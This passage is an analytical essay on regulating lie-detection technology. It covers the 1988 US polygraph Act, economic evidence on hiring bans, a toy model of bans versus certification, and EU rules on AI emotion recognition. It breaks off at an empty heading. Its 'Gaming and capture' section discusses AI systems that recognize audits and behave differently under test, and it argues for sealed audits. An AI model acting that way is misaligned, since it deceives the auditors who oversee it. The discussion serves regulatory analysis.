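The Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division enforces the Act, along with the minimum wage, overtime, child labor and family leave laws. Its published totals don't show how often it finds polygraph violations. The department's *Wage and Hour Maintains High Enforcement Levels in Fiscal Year 2004* lists 37,842 concluded cases. About 31,400 came under the main wage law and 3,350 were family leave complaints. That leaves about 3,000 for all the other laws the division enforces, including the polygraph Act, although investigators may also have found polygraph violations during wage cases.

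More recent totals also lack a separate figure for polygraphs. The Department of Labor's *All Acts* shows that the division concluded 33,146 cases in fiscal 2013 and 16,924 in 2025, while its penalties rose from $16.2 million to $58.7 million. These totals therefore don't show whether employers mostly obey the Act or mostly avoid detection. A proper count would start with the case-level records in a separate Department of Labor database.

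Individual cases show that some employers still break the law in ways Congress foresaw. Two Phoenix employers broke it just by requesting a test. In August 2019 the Department of Labor announced that a judge had ordered a medical clinic to pay $15,000 for asking five employees to take polygraph tests after repeated cash shortages, without reasonable suspicion of any of them. According to the department, a company that installed kitchens and baths agreed to pay a $15,000 penalty and $15,000 in lost wages over a request to a single employee.

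Employees have also sued, and courts have had to decide how much suspicion an employer needs to request a test. In *Polkey v. Transtecs* (2005), a Navy contractor asked its mailroom staff to take polygraph tests after someone had opened undelivered mail. A federal appeals court ruled for the mailroom supervisor, who had refused the test. The contractor could show that she had access to the mail but had no particular reason to suspect her. It also could not use the national security exemption, which covers only tests the government gives.

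A bank with better evidence won in *Cummings v. Washington Mutual* (2011), where the court ruled that it could lawfully ask a branch manager to take a polygraph test. Hinshaw's *EPPA Permits Employer to Request Polygraph Test After Receiving Credible Evidence* (2011) recounts that the bank had found $58,000 missing from the branch. Surveillance video showed that the manager had told staff to ignore some of the rules against theft, and employees confirmed that he had repeatedly broken them himself. The two rulings suggest that courts have read the specific-incident exemption much as Congress wrote it.

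*Veazey v. Communications & Cable of Chicago* (1999) concerned the meaning of "lie detector". An employer suspected a worker of leaving a threatening voice message and dismissed him when he refused to read the message into a tape recorder. A lower court threw out his claim because a tape recorder does not detect lies. The appeals court revived it, reasoning that the Act could still apply if the employer meant to run the recording through a separate device used to judge honesty.

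### What happens when employers lose a hiring signal

No study appears to have isolated the Act's effect on hiring, wages or theft. The federal law changed much less in the states that already barred employers from even asking for a test than in the 28 that had no law or only regulated testing. Researchers could therefore have compared how hiring changed in the two groups after 1988.

Economists have used this method to study other bans, and some of their results are worrying. When employers lose information about individuals, they may guess from what they know or believe about each person's group. A ban can then help the people it was meant to protect while harming others whom employers can't easily tell apart from them.

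The best-known example is "ban the box", state and local rules that stop employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after the rules took effect. Among employers that had asked about records, white applicants received 7 percent more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the rules and 43 percent more after. Some employers had apparently started to assume that Black applicants were more likely to have a record, and Black applicants without one had lost a way to show it.

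*The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"* (Doleac and Hansen, 2020) found a similar pattern in national data on employment rather than callbacks. It compared places that adopted the rules at different times. Employment among young Black men without a college degree fell by 3.4 percentage points, or about 5 percent. But *Ban the Box, Convictions, and Public Employment* (Craigie, 2020), which looked only at government jobs, found that people with convictions became about 30 percent more likely to hold such a job, with no sign of new discrimination against young minority men. The harm may depend on the employer, since public agencies often have more formal hiring rules, which leave less room for guessing who has a record.

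Bans on credit checks have had similar effects. In *Deleting a Signal*, Bartik and Nelson (2016) estimated these effects using differences in when states adopted the bans and which jobs they covered. Black job seekers found work 7 to 16 percent more slowly under the bans, and Black new hires became about 3 percentage points more likely to leave or lose the job soon afterward. This surprised many supporters, who had expected the bans to help Black applicants because their credit scores are lower on average. The likely explanation is that credit reports had helped employers identify good Black applicants whom they misjudged in interviews.

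These findings apply only partly to the polygraph. A criminal record or a credit report contains real information, even if employers misuse it. Polygraph results may have contained very little, and an employer should not choose any worse after losing a nearly random signal. But employers' beliefs also matter. A store manager who trusted the polygraph would have felt less sure about applicants without it, and might have fallen back on stereotypes about who steals.

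The written tests probably reduced this risk. *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (Autor and Scarborough, 2008) studied a retail chain whose 1,363 stores replaced informal screening with a computerized personality test. Minority applicants scored worse on the test, yet the stores hired as many of them as before, and new employees of all groups stayed about 10 percent longer. The chain wasn't replacing a polygraph, and its test wasn't sold mainly as a measure of honesty. But the study suggests that a store with a written test may rely less on a manager's impressions than one with no test.

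The polygraph itself may also have been biased. If truthful people from stigmatized groups react more strongly to an accusation, as some of the National Research Council's evidence suggested, removing the test would have helped them. The Act could have widened or narrowed racial gaps in hiring, depending on which effect was larger.

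## When a ban does better than certification

The 1988 Act bans most polygraph screening but allows tests of suspects under strict conditions. For another disputed use, the choice between a ban and certification depends on how much good and harm the use can do, and on how well a certifier can separate good systems from bad ones. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how these factors combine.

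### An illustrative model

Suppose developers offer many systems for the same use. A share *g* are good, and each produces a benefit *B*. The rest are bad, and each does harm *L*. With no rule, the average value per system is *gB* − (1 − *g*)*L*.

A certifier examines every system at a cost of *C* each. It passes a good system with probability *t* and a bad one with probability *f*, and systems that fail stay off the market. So:

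**value of certification = *gtB* − (1 − *g*)*fL* − *C***

A ban keeps every system off the market. It produces no benefit and no harm, and its value is zero minus the cost of enforcing it. Leaving both costs aside for now, certification beats a ban only if *gtB* is larger than (1 − *g*)*fL*, which means:

***t* / *f* > (1 − *g*)*L* / (*gB*)**

The left side measures how well the certifier tells good systems from bad ones. A ratio of 9 means a good system is nine times as likely to pass as a bad one. The right side compares the harm all the bad systems could do with the benefit all the good ones could bring. If good systems are rare or bad ones are very harmful, the certifier has to be very good at telling them apart.

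Suppose one system in five is good and *B* and *L* both equal 1. The threshold is then 0.8 / 0.2, or 4.

| Rule | *t* | *f* | *t* / *f* | Average value per system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | – | – | – | −0.60 |
| Weak certifier | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.18 − 0.24 = −0.06 |
| Ban | – | – | – | 0 |
| Strong certifier | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.18 − 0.08 = +0.10 |

A ban would do better than the weak certifier, even though the certifier prevents nine-tenths of the loss that an unregulated market would cause. Anyone who compared the certifier only with no regulation would call it a success.

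A certifier faces the same base-rate problem as a polygraph examiner. Of every 100 systems, the weak certifier passes 18 good ones and 24 bad ones, so only 43 percent of certified systems are good. The strong certifier raises this to 69 percent. When *B* and *L* are equal, certification beats a ban only if more than half of the certified systems are good. If the harm from a bad system were four times the benefit from a good one, the share would have to exceed 80 percent.

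A certifier can lower *f* by making the check stricter, but this usually lowers *t* too. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a theoretical paper on certifying AI agents, models a certifier that measures an agent's risk with random error. If the certifier demands high confidence, its effective standard becomes stricter than the official one, and some qualified agents fail. The paper therefore recommends monitoring, liability and suspension for unsafe agents that pass, and appeals and retesting for qualified agents that fail.

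### Certificates that carry no information

If *t* equals *f*, the value of certification before costs is *t* × [*gB* − (1 − *g*)*L*], where the part in brackets is the value of having no rule. Such a certificate removes systems at random, so it cannot make a class of use beneficial if that class is harmful on average. In the example, setting *t* and *f* to 0.9 gives a value of −0.54. Examiner licensing for polygraph screening was close to this kind of certificate, because it tested whether examiners knew their trade and not whether the method worked on job applicants.

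An uninformative certificate can be worse than no rule if people trust the label and use certified systems more. If use doubles, the loss doubles from 0.54 to 1.08, compared with 0.60 in an unregulated market. In this example, any increase in use above about 11 percent makes the certificate worse than no rule. The strong certifier's label is informative, so doubling the use of the systems it certifies would double the gain.

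The "trust" seals that companies display on websites to reassure customers about privacy and safety show that *f* can exceed *t* in practice. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) shows that a seal should raise a customer's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to receive it than untrustworthy ones. This test is much easier than beating a ban, but the best-known seal, from TRUSTe, failed it. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* reports that among more than 500,000 popular sites, 5.4 percent of those with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of the others. If only a small share of sites had the seal, an untrustworthy site was about 2.2 times as likely to have it as a trustworthy one.

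TRUSTe (2006) rejected this conclusion, replying that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both sides' figures could be right, because a certifier can reject some applicants and still attract a worse group than average. Edelman's measure also differed from TRUSTe's rules. It used software from SiteAdvisor, a company Edelman advised, that looked for problems such as junk mail and spyware. The study is therefore better evidence that the seal misled customers than that TRUSTe misapplied its own standards. BBBOnline, a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements, did have some positive value.

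### Gaming and capture

The model treats *f* as fixed, but developers want to pass and will adapt to the check. An AI system may also behave differently when it can tell a test from real use. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) calculates how much this could affect an audit of 400 cases. Every system in the table below fails too often in real use to deserve a certificate.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing if the system never recognizes the audit | If it recognizes it half the time | If it always recognizes it |
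|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.2% | 8.7% | 74.3% |
| 8% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 37.1% |
| 10% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.2% |

In the illustrative model, certification and a ban are equally good when *t* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.225. If gaming raised *f* from 0.1 to 0.743 with *t* still at 0.9, the value of certification would fall from +0.10 to −0.41. These calculations rest on assumptions about how systems behave, and the effect is largest for systems that narrowly miss the standard, which may do less harm than worse ones. Still, the results give a regulator a strong reason to make test cases indistinguishable from real ones. In the paper's calculation, a sealed audit of this kind keeps a system's chance of wrongly passing at 0.2 percent or less.

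A company can also game the measure without changing the system. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) considers an online platform that knows how auditors will measure harmful content. The platform can choose which version of the content the audit picks up, which improves its score without reducing the harm. Giving auditors full access to the data doesn't solve this, because the weakness is in how they defined the measure.

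Some standards are easier to game than others. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), the regulator sees only how a system behaves on a limited set of tests. The paper shows that an effective rule exists if the forbidden patterns of test results form a credal set. Roughly, this means that any mixture of two forbidden patterns is also forbidden, so a provider can't combine two bad systems into one that looks acceptable.

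A certifier may have a reason to let *f* rise. TRUSTe's fees came from the companies it certified, so higher standards would have driven customers away. Edelman found that TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not required any changes in response, and cites a report that it revoked only two certificates in ten years. Many of the complaints may have been trivial, but a certifier that almost never revokes a certificate gives little sign that it is looking for bad systems.

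Bans are also subject to this kind of pressure, which economists call capture. Companies can lobby for an exemption, as the drug and security industries did in the 1980s. But an exemption is written into the law, where opponents can see it, while a certifier can lower its standards one case at a time.

### Substitutes and enforcement

A ban has a value of zero only if people stop using the banned systems and do nothing harmful instead. After 1988, many employers turned to written integrity tests, which also rejected many honest people. If users who lose a system switch to something that causes an average loss of 0.10, the ban's value falls from zero to −0.10.

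The ban is still slightly better than the weak certifier. The weak certifier scores −0.06 before switching is counted, but it rejects 58 percent of systems, and the users of those systems also switch to the substitute. This adds a loss of about 0.06, for a total of about −0.12. The weak certifier is better only if the average loss from the substitute is above about 0.14. A legislature should therefore ask how bad the substitute is, as well as whether people will use it.

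Some users will also ignore the ban. If one in ten does, and their results are as bad as in an unregulated market, the ban's value is −0.06, the same as the weak certifier's. This comparison favors the certifier because it assumes that nobody uses an uncertified system.

Bans are usually cheaper to enforce than certification, because applicants can recognize a forbidden request themselves. Only someone with data and expertise can tell whether a certified product still meets an accuracy standard. The strong certifier gains 0.10 per system before costs, so a ban is better if certifying a system costs over 0.10 more than enforcing the ban. The ban's cost advantage shrinks when it has complicated exemptions, because inspectors then have to check the conditions of each one.

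### Learning whether a use works

In the model so far, the regulator knows how many systems are good. But in many disputes, experts disagree about whether the use works at all, and a good rule should help settle that question.

Economists have long argued that waiting can be valuable when a decision is irreversible. The idea goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), which considers whether to develop a wilderness that nobody could later restore. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, defines "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Delay has this value only when the consequences are uncertain, the decision can't be undone, and there is a chance to learn more.

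Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that a use is sound and provides 1 unit of benefit a year, and a 40 percent chance that it is harmful and does 1 unit of harm a year. Adopting it now has an expected value of 0.2 a year. Suppose also that researchers will know in a year whether it is sound, and that nobody can undo adoption. Waiting gives up 0.2 in the first year, but society then adopts the use only if it is sound, which raises the expected value to 0.6 a year. Waiting is therefore the better choice by the end of the second year.

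This argument holds only if we learn something while we wait. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that the 1974 paper assumed information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. Economists who study AI regulation disagree about the same assumption.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about the danger of a new technology over time, however widely people use it, and that some industries may be unable to stop using it after a disaster. Under these assumptions, gradual adoption is best, and it may help to impose a moratorium in the industries where the technology could do the most harm, prohibiting its use there until the risk is low enough.

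Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harms come to light only through real use. A ban then prevents regulators from gathering evidence that could show the use is sound. If adoption is reversible, even a somewhat pessimistic regulator may do best to allow the use and stop it if harm appears.

We can see why from the illustrative numbers. Let 0.2 now be the chance that the whole use is sound. Allowing it everywhere for a year has an expected value of −0.60. If that year settles the question, society can keep the use if it is sound and drop it if it is harmful, for an expected gain of 0.20 in each later year. Three later years of gains would offset the first year's expected loss. If a trial on 5 percent of users would settle the question just as well, its expected loss would be only 0.03, making it much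 better than full release.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion. In their model, the regulator either allows full release or, when uncertainty is high, requires a test on a limited number of users and then approves or withdraws the system. This works better than taxing the developer for harm, because an optimistic developer expects to pay little tax. But if release is irreversible, the regulator can't withdraw the system after a test, so it must allow or forbid it on the evidence it already has. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) supports a more gradual version, in which the regulator raises or lowers the limit on use only as its own belief about safety changes.

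These models assume that someone will notice the harm. In Gans's model, a period without signs of damage makes the regulator more confident that the use is safe. That confidence would have been a mistake with polygraph screening, because an employer who rejected an honest applicant never saw how that person would have performed, and the applicant often could not prove the test was wrong. Decades of use therefore produced very little evidence about accuracy. A useful trial would have needed to follow applicants who failed as well as those who passed, as the five studies of integrity tests did. Regulators learn from allowing a disputed use only if they also require this kind of follow-up.

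### Approval, withdrawal and liability

A legislature can also let people use a system and make its owner pay for any harm. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations for choosing between such liability and safety rules:

- whether private parties or the regulator know more about the risk
- whether the party responsible could pay for all the harm
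- whether that party would face a lawsuit at all
- how much each system costs to run

Liability would have been a weak remedy for polygraph screening, mainly because few rejected applicants would have sued. They often could not show that the test was wrong, and one lost job opportunity would seldom have justified the cost of a lawsuit. Companies that do not expect to pay for failures also have little reason to check their systems. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that as liability approaches zero, spending on verification falls toward the minimum feasible level.

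In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell found that whether liability or regulation works better alone depends on the case, but that using both is generally best. The 1988 Act uses both, since it forbids most tests and lets workers sue.

Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, add the power to withdraw a product after its release. In their model, the developer pays for tests before release and eventually gives up or brings the product to market. Evidence continues to arrive after release, and enough bad news leads to withdrawal. Developers don't bear all the harm of a bad product, so without regulation they would release it immediately and never withdraw it. But they may receive only part of the benefit of a good one, which can make them test too little.

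The best rule therefore depends on how much a good product helps people other than its maker. If this benefit is large, as with a vaccine, the regulator should encourage testing by setting lenient standards for approval and withdrawal and protecting the maker from lawsuits. If the benefit is small, liability helps discourage developers from pursuing weak projects. Henry and colleagues think this fits existing practice, in which ordinary products face mainly liability, aircraft face both liability and fairly lenient certification, and drugs face long trials but few lawsuits.

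Lenient approval is reasonable only if withdrawing it later works. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies activities whose effects become clear only after they begin, when they are costly to reverse. Mergers are an example, because combined companies are hard to separate. Disputed AI uses vary in how easily they can be reversed. A company can switch off a hiring program in a day, but it can't easily find and compensate the people the program wrongly rejected.

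### Uses that may be wrong even when accurate

All of this assumes that an accurate system does no harm, but some objections to a use have nothing to do with error. Suppose employers had a perfect lie detector and used it when asking applicants about their politics, health or sexual behavior. Its accuracy would make the invasion of privacy worse, because applicants could no longer conceal anything.

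The model can include this objection as a harm *R* that every use causes, whether the system is good or bad. A good system is then worth *B* − *R*. If *R* is larger than *B*, no certificate can justify the use, even if the certifier never makes a mistake. Many people who object on grounds of rights would reject this calculation and say that an employer may not force a worker to reveal private thoughts, even if the benefit to the employer is larger than the harm to the worker.

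Such an argument is strongest when the use can't happen without the wrong. A law can often address coercion without banning the test. It can forbid employers to punish people who refuse, as the Defense Department's polygraph rules did for its employees. That protection works less well in hiring, where an employer can give another reason for choosing someone else. Intrusive questions can also be banned separately, and some states did this without banning the polygraph. Anyone proposing a ban because of coercion or intrusive questions needs to explain why narrower protections would fail.

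A ban based on an objection to probing people's minds under pressure should have different exemptions from a ban based on inaccuracy. Evidence that a test works for specific incidents justifies an exemption for them if the objection is that the test doesn't work, but not if the objection is to the probing itself. The 1988 Act combined the two approaches. It allowed tests with better evidence behind them but prohibited questions about religion, politics and sex even in those tests.

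In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make a different argument against a whole class of uses. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict a person's future and making a decision about that person based on the prediction. Examples include software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime or whether an applicant will do well in a job. The researchers reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight influential ones.

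Wang and colleagues identified seven flaws and found at least partial evidence of each in all eight cases. Most concern whether the system achieves its stated goal. Developers often predict something they can measure instead of what they care about. One health program used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for medical need, although people with poor access to care may cost less because they receive less. Systems can also be less accurate outside the developer's own tests. The company Epic claimed that its program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous response to infection, scored 0.76 to 0.83 on an accuracy index where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Wang and colleagues report that a later study found a score of 0.63.

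One flaw is closer to a question of rights. People need a way to challenge decisions about them, but an effective appeal process uses up much of the time and money that automation was supposed to save.

Wang and colleagues conclude that any such system is illegitimate by default unless its developer can explain how it avoids these flaws. This presumption is weaker than an absolute ban. They chose their eight cases for importance and drew the list of flaws from past controversies, so their evidence shows that the flaws are common in prominent systems but not how often they occur overall. Defenders of prediction point out that the alternatives also have flaws, since human judgment can be inconsistent and biased, and simple eligibility rules are often crude. Whether prediction is worse than these alternatives has to be settled separately for each use.

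### The case against bans

A ban blocks every good system along with the bad ones. In the example with the strong certifier, this mistake causes a loss of 0.10 per system. Legislators may overlook this loss because the victims of a bad product can testify, while nobody knows who would have benefited from a good product that never reached the market.

The case for a ban can also depend on the share of systems that are good, which nobody knows. With the weak certifier, certification loses 0.06 if 20 percent of systems are good and gains 0.06 if 30 percent are. Experts who disagree about whether a use works could easily differ by more than 10 percentage points, so a legislature that bans the use would be acting on one side's guess.

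A ban can also discourage improvements to a technology after legislators have judged it. The 1988 Act's ban on "similar" devices would cover even an accurate one, which reduces the reward for building it. Uncertainty about future rules may have a similar effect. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent after it became possible that product liability would be extended. That study concerned liability, not a ban, and fewer patents may not mean fewer useful implants. In another paper, on regulating the direction of innovation, Gans found that liability after the fact outperforms advance restrictions in many scenarios. Shavell's four considerations suggest that liability is less likely to do better when victims cannot identify the harm or sue.

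Much of the disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. When Congress debated polygraph screening, there was almost no research on whether it worked, so the burden of proof mattered more than the evidence. Screening would have continued if critics had been required to prove that it failed, and stopped if employers had been required to prove that it worked.

It makes sense to place this burden on developers and users because they have the data, profit from the system, and can usually run a test more cheaply than a rejected applicant can. But the cost of proof may leave the market to large companies. And if one company's research would open the market to all its competitors, each may wait for another to pay. After 1988, nobody did the missing research on polygraph screening, although federal agencies continued to screen people and could have funded it. A ban that puts the burden on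 developers should therefore state what evidence would lift it and allow supervised research in the meantime, because otherwise it is permanent in practice.

Stating that evidence in advance is difficult. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major framework for regulating AI sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk. The paper proposes that a public authority set a maximum probability of failure and the range of conditions it applies to, and that the developer then test the system against that limit. The method produced a usable certificate for an automatic emergency braking system, where it is fairly clear what counts as a failure. The paper leaves open how to govern general-purpose models. Software meant to detect dishonesty or emotion poses an earlier problem, because experts may not agree on how to tell whether its answers are right.

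### Conditions to check in other cases

The model and the polygraph case suggest eight questions to ask about any disputed use, some more important than others. If the use would be wrong even with a perfect system, the system's accuracy doesn't matter. If nobody can measure whether the system works, nobody can estimate *t* and *f*, so there is little basis for certifying it.

| Question | Answer that favors a ban | Answer that favors certification |
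|---|---|---|
| Would the use be acceptable if it were perfectly accurate? | No, and narrower protections would not fix the problem | Yes |
| Can anyone measure whether it works in the setting where people use it? | Experts cannot agree on what counts as a correct result | An authority can state a failure limit and test it |
| Is the class of use harmful on average, and can the certifier tell good systems from bad? | Harmful on average, and *t* / *f* is unknown or below the threshold | Beneficial on average, or *t* / *f* is clearly above the threshold |
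| Can developers or systems game the check? | They can recognize the test or choose what it measures | Test cases look like real use |
| Does the certifier have reason to refuse? | It depends on the companies it certifies and rarely revokes a certificate | It is independent and does refuse or revoke certificates |
| What will people use instead? | Something less harmful, or nothing | Something at least as harmful |
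| Will mistakes come to light in time to reverse them? | Harm is hidden or irreversible | Harm is visible and withdrawal is quick |
| Who can recognize a violation? | Ordinary people can recognize a forbidden use, but only experts can check a standard | Inspectors can check the standard at a reasonable cost |

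## Bans on AI that infers emotion or deception

Some companies now sell software that they say can infer from physical signs what a person feels or whether they are lying, as polygraph examiners claimed to do. The EU has banned much of this software from workplaces and schools since February 2025, and California passed its own workplace ban in September 2026. Both laws have exemptions that resemble those in the 1988 Act. That Act may already forbid some of these products.

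### What the software does

Emotion recognition software analyzes recordings of people. In video, it finds the face in each frame and tracks movements such as a raised eyebrow or a tightened lip. In audio, it measures pitch, loudness, speed and pauses. Some programs also analyze the words. Developers train a statistical model on recordings that people have labeled "angry", "happy" and so on, and the model turns new measurements into a score for each emotion.

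Employers usually want something more practical than an emotion score. *The Modern Lie Detector* (Hinkle 2021) describes video interviews in which software analyzes an applicant's tone of voice, word choice and facial movements to look for desirable character traits. In a call center, similar software can track whether an agent sounds angry. Patty, an AI assistant that Burger King announced in 2026, is a milder product. HR Dive reports that it runs in employees' headsets and can identify when they use phrases associated with friendliness.

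AI lie detectors analyze people as they answer questions. In iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded research project that ended in 2019, an animated border guard questioned travelers through a webcam while software looked for signs of deception in their faces.

### How well it works

The main scientific objection comes from *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a review of research on facial movements. It found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. But expressions vary widely between cultures, situations and individuals, and the same expression can go with several emotions. According to Barrett's summary of the data, angry people scowl less than 30 percent of the time.

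Suppose an employer's software checks a worker's face 1,000 times and reports anger whenever it detects a scowl. The worker is angry during 100 of those checks, and scowls 30 percent of the time when angry and 5 percent of the time otherwise, perhaps from concentration. Even if the software correctly identifies every scowl, 45 of its 75 reports of anger, or 60 percent, will be wrong, and it will miss 70 of the 100 angry moments.

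Developers can reply that their systems combine the face with voice, words and context, which should help. The 2019 review also predates today's AI models. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six language models standard tests that ask how someone in a described situation would feel or should respond. The models averaged about 81 percent, and people averaged 56 percent.

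This is strong evidence that the models know a lot about emotions, but not that they can tell what a particular employee feels. The tests describe the situation in words and have an answer key, while a manager's recording has neither. Developers often check their software against labels from people who watched the same recording, so a high accuracy figure may show only that the software agrees with those observers. If both mistake concentration for anger, the error doesn't appear in the results. Confessions caused a similar problem in polygraph research.

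Researchers who study deception can arrange for people to lie or tell the truth, so they know which statements are false. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) used this approach to test simulated AI judges on recordings of people. The judges caught 85.8 percent of lies but recognized only 19.5 percent of true statements, because they judged most statements to be lies. In a less confrontational setting, they leaned toward believing people instead.

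If 5 percent of job applicants were lying, judges with those error rates would flag about 43 of 50 liars and 765 of 950 honest applicants. Only 5.3 percent of the flagged applicants would be lying, so an employer would learn almost nothing from a failed test. Models have improved since this study, and a system built for the task might do better than a general model acting as a judge. People are not good at this either. An older review, Bond and DePaulo (2006), found that they correctly tell lies from truth about 54 percent of the time.

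Vendors have often defended these products on grounds other than accuracy. HireVue, one of the best-known sellers of video interviews, stopped analyzing applicants' facial expressions in January 2021. Hinkle reports that its chief executive, Kevin Parker, defended the technology by citing a 2019 audit that had found no bias, and blamed "public outcry" for the decision. An audit for bias addresses a real concern, since vendors present their software as a way to reduce the prejudice of human interviewers. But the audit did not settle whether facial movements predict job performance, because a test that misjudges every group equally often would pass it.

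### What the EU forbids at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the ban covers placing such a system on the market, putting it into service for this purpose, and using it. Vendors and employers can therefore both break the law, whereas the 1988 US polygraph law is aimed at employers.

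The ban did not appear in the European Commission's original 2021 proposal, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. In 2023 the European Parliament voted for a wider ban that also covered police and border authorities. Only the workplace and education parts survived negotiations with the member states' governments.

The recitals, the explanatory text that precedes the Act's articles, give two reasons for the ban. The first is that emotional expression varies across cultures, across situations and within one person, so the systems have limited reliability and may not work well outside the setting where developers tested them. This closely follows the argument of the 2019 review. The second is that the imbalance of power at work and in education makes an intrusive and unreliable system more likely to harm the people it monitors.

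The definition of emotion recognition narrows the ban considerably. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) explains that a system counts only if it infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behavior. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give examples of how this limits the ban.

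The EU ban prohibits employers from inferring employees' emotions from the way they type, because keystroke patterns are biometric data. But CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* lists inference from written text among the uses that the ban does not cover. If an employee writes an angry email, the employer may use software to infer their mood from the words but not from how hard or fast they hit the keys. The words may well be better evidence, so the distinction makes some scientific sense. It makes less sense as a protection for employees, who may find it just as intrusive for software to scan their messages for anger.

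In the other example, a call center may not use voice recognition to track its employees' emotions, but it may track its customers' emotions on the same calls. The difference follows from the concern about power at work, since a customer can hang up more easily than an employee can quit. But a manager may still think badly of an agent whose customers keep sounding angry, even if the software never analyzes the agent's voice.

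The ban also covers job recruitment and admission tests for students. It does not cover physical states such as pain or fatigue, because the definition of emotion excludes them. An airline may therefore use AI to detect a tired pilot without relying on the safety exception.

The guidelines interpret both exceptions narrowly. Safety means protecting life and health, not property from theft or fraud, so the argument that won American drug companies their polygraph exemption would fail in Europe. An employer also can't use the medical exception to screen its staff for burnout or depression. However, the guidelines are not binding. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that authoritative interpretation is a matter for the EU's Court of Justice.

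The ban may not cover all lie detection. Article 5(1)(f) refers to inferring emotions, and dishonesty is not an emotion. A system that relies on detecting nervousness or fear would probably be banned because it infers an emotion. But a vendor could argue that its software estimates the probability of lying directly from facial movements, without inferring an emotion. The definition of emotion recognition includes intentions, which might cover an intent to deceive, but a court would have to decide. The 1988 Act has the opposite gap, since it covers judgments of honesty but not of mood.

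Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. No authority appears to have announced such a fine. This may be because employers stopped using these systems, regulators have been slow to start enforcing the ban, or employees rarely find out that the systems are being used.

Some of the clearest enforcement came under data protection law, before the AI Act's ban. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, roughly €650,000, after the bank used AI to detect emotions in recorded customer calls. The ban would not stop a bank from analyzing its customers' emotions, so data protection law still restricts uses that the ban does not cover.

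### The EU's separate rule for AI polygraphs

Outside workplaces and education, the AI Act mostly regulates emotion recognition instead of banning it, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out. Annex III of the Act lists these systems as "high-risk", so they must meet requirements such as accuracy, documentation and human oversight. The EU has delayed these requirements.

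Two entries concern lie detection. Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces the law enforcement entry, which covers AI systems that support the police "as polygraphs or similar tools". The other covers the same tools in migration, asylum and border control. Both apply only where EU or national law already permits the use, so the list does not authorize any police force to use an AI polygraph, and a member state can still forbid it.

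The European Commission gives an example of the border entry on its AI Act help pages. Airport border guards interview a traveler they have taken aside for a second inspection, and an AI system analyzes the traveler's words and non-verbal behavior.

The second inspection matters because of the base rate. Suppose a system is right 75 percent of the time about both liars and honest travelers, roughly what iBorderCtrl's developers reported from an early test with 32 people. If officers used it on everyone and one traveler in 1,000 was hiding something serious, about 0.3 percent of the people it flagged would be guilty. If officers used it only on people they already had reason to suspect, and one in five was guilty, about 43 percent of those flagged would be guilty. That could help direct an investigation, but most of the people flagged would still be innocent. The entry in Annex III covers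 both uses.

The EU and the United States both exempt some government uses, but not the same ones. The 1988 Act lets public bodies test their own staff and applicants without conditions. The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work applies to public employers too, so a police force may not infer its officers' emotions, though it may be able to use an AI polygraph on a suspect. Europe therefore protects public employees better than the United States does, and it also regulates tests outside employment, which the 1988 Act does not cover. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so an intelligence agency could remain free to test its staff.

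Neither of the recitals' reasons for the ban justifies exempting police and border authorities. Facial expressions are no better a guide to emotion at an airport than in an office, and an asylum seeker has less power to refuse than most employees do. As with the 1988 exemptions, the best defense is that the stakes are higher and that the result will only prompt further questions. On its help pages, the Commission partly acknowledges the danger by calling accuracy and transparency particularly important for people in this position. This supports strict certification, but these tools can be certified only if someone can show that they work.

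### Whether the 1988 Act already covers AI interviews

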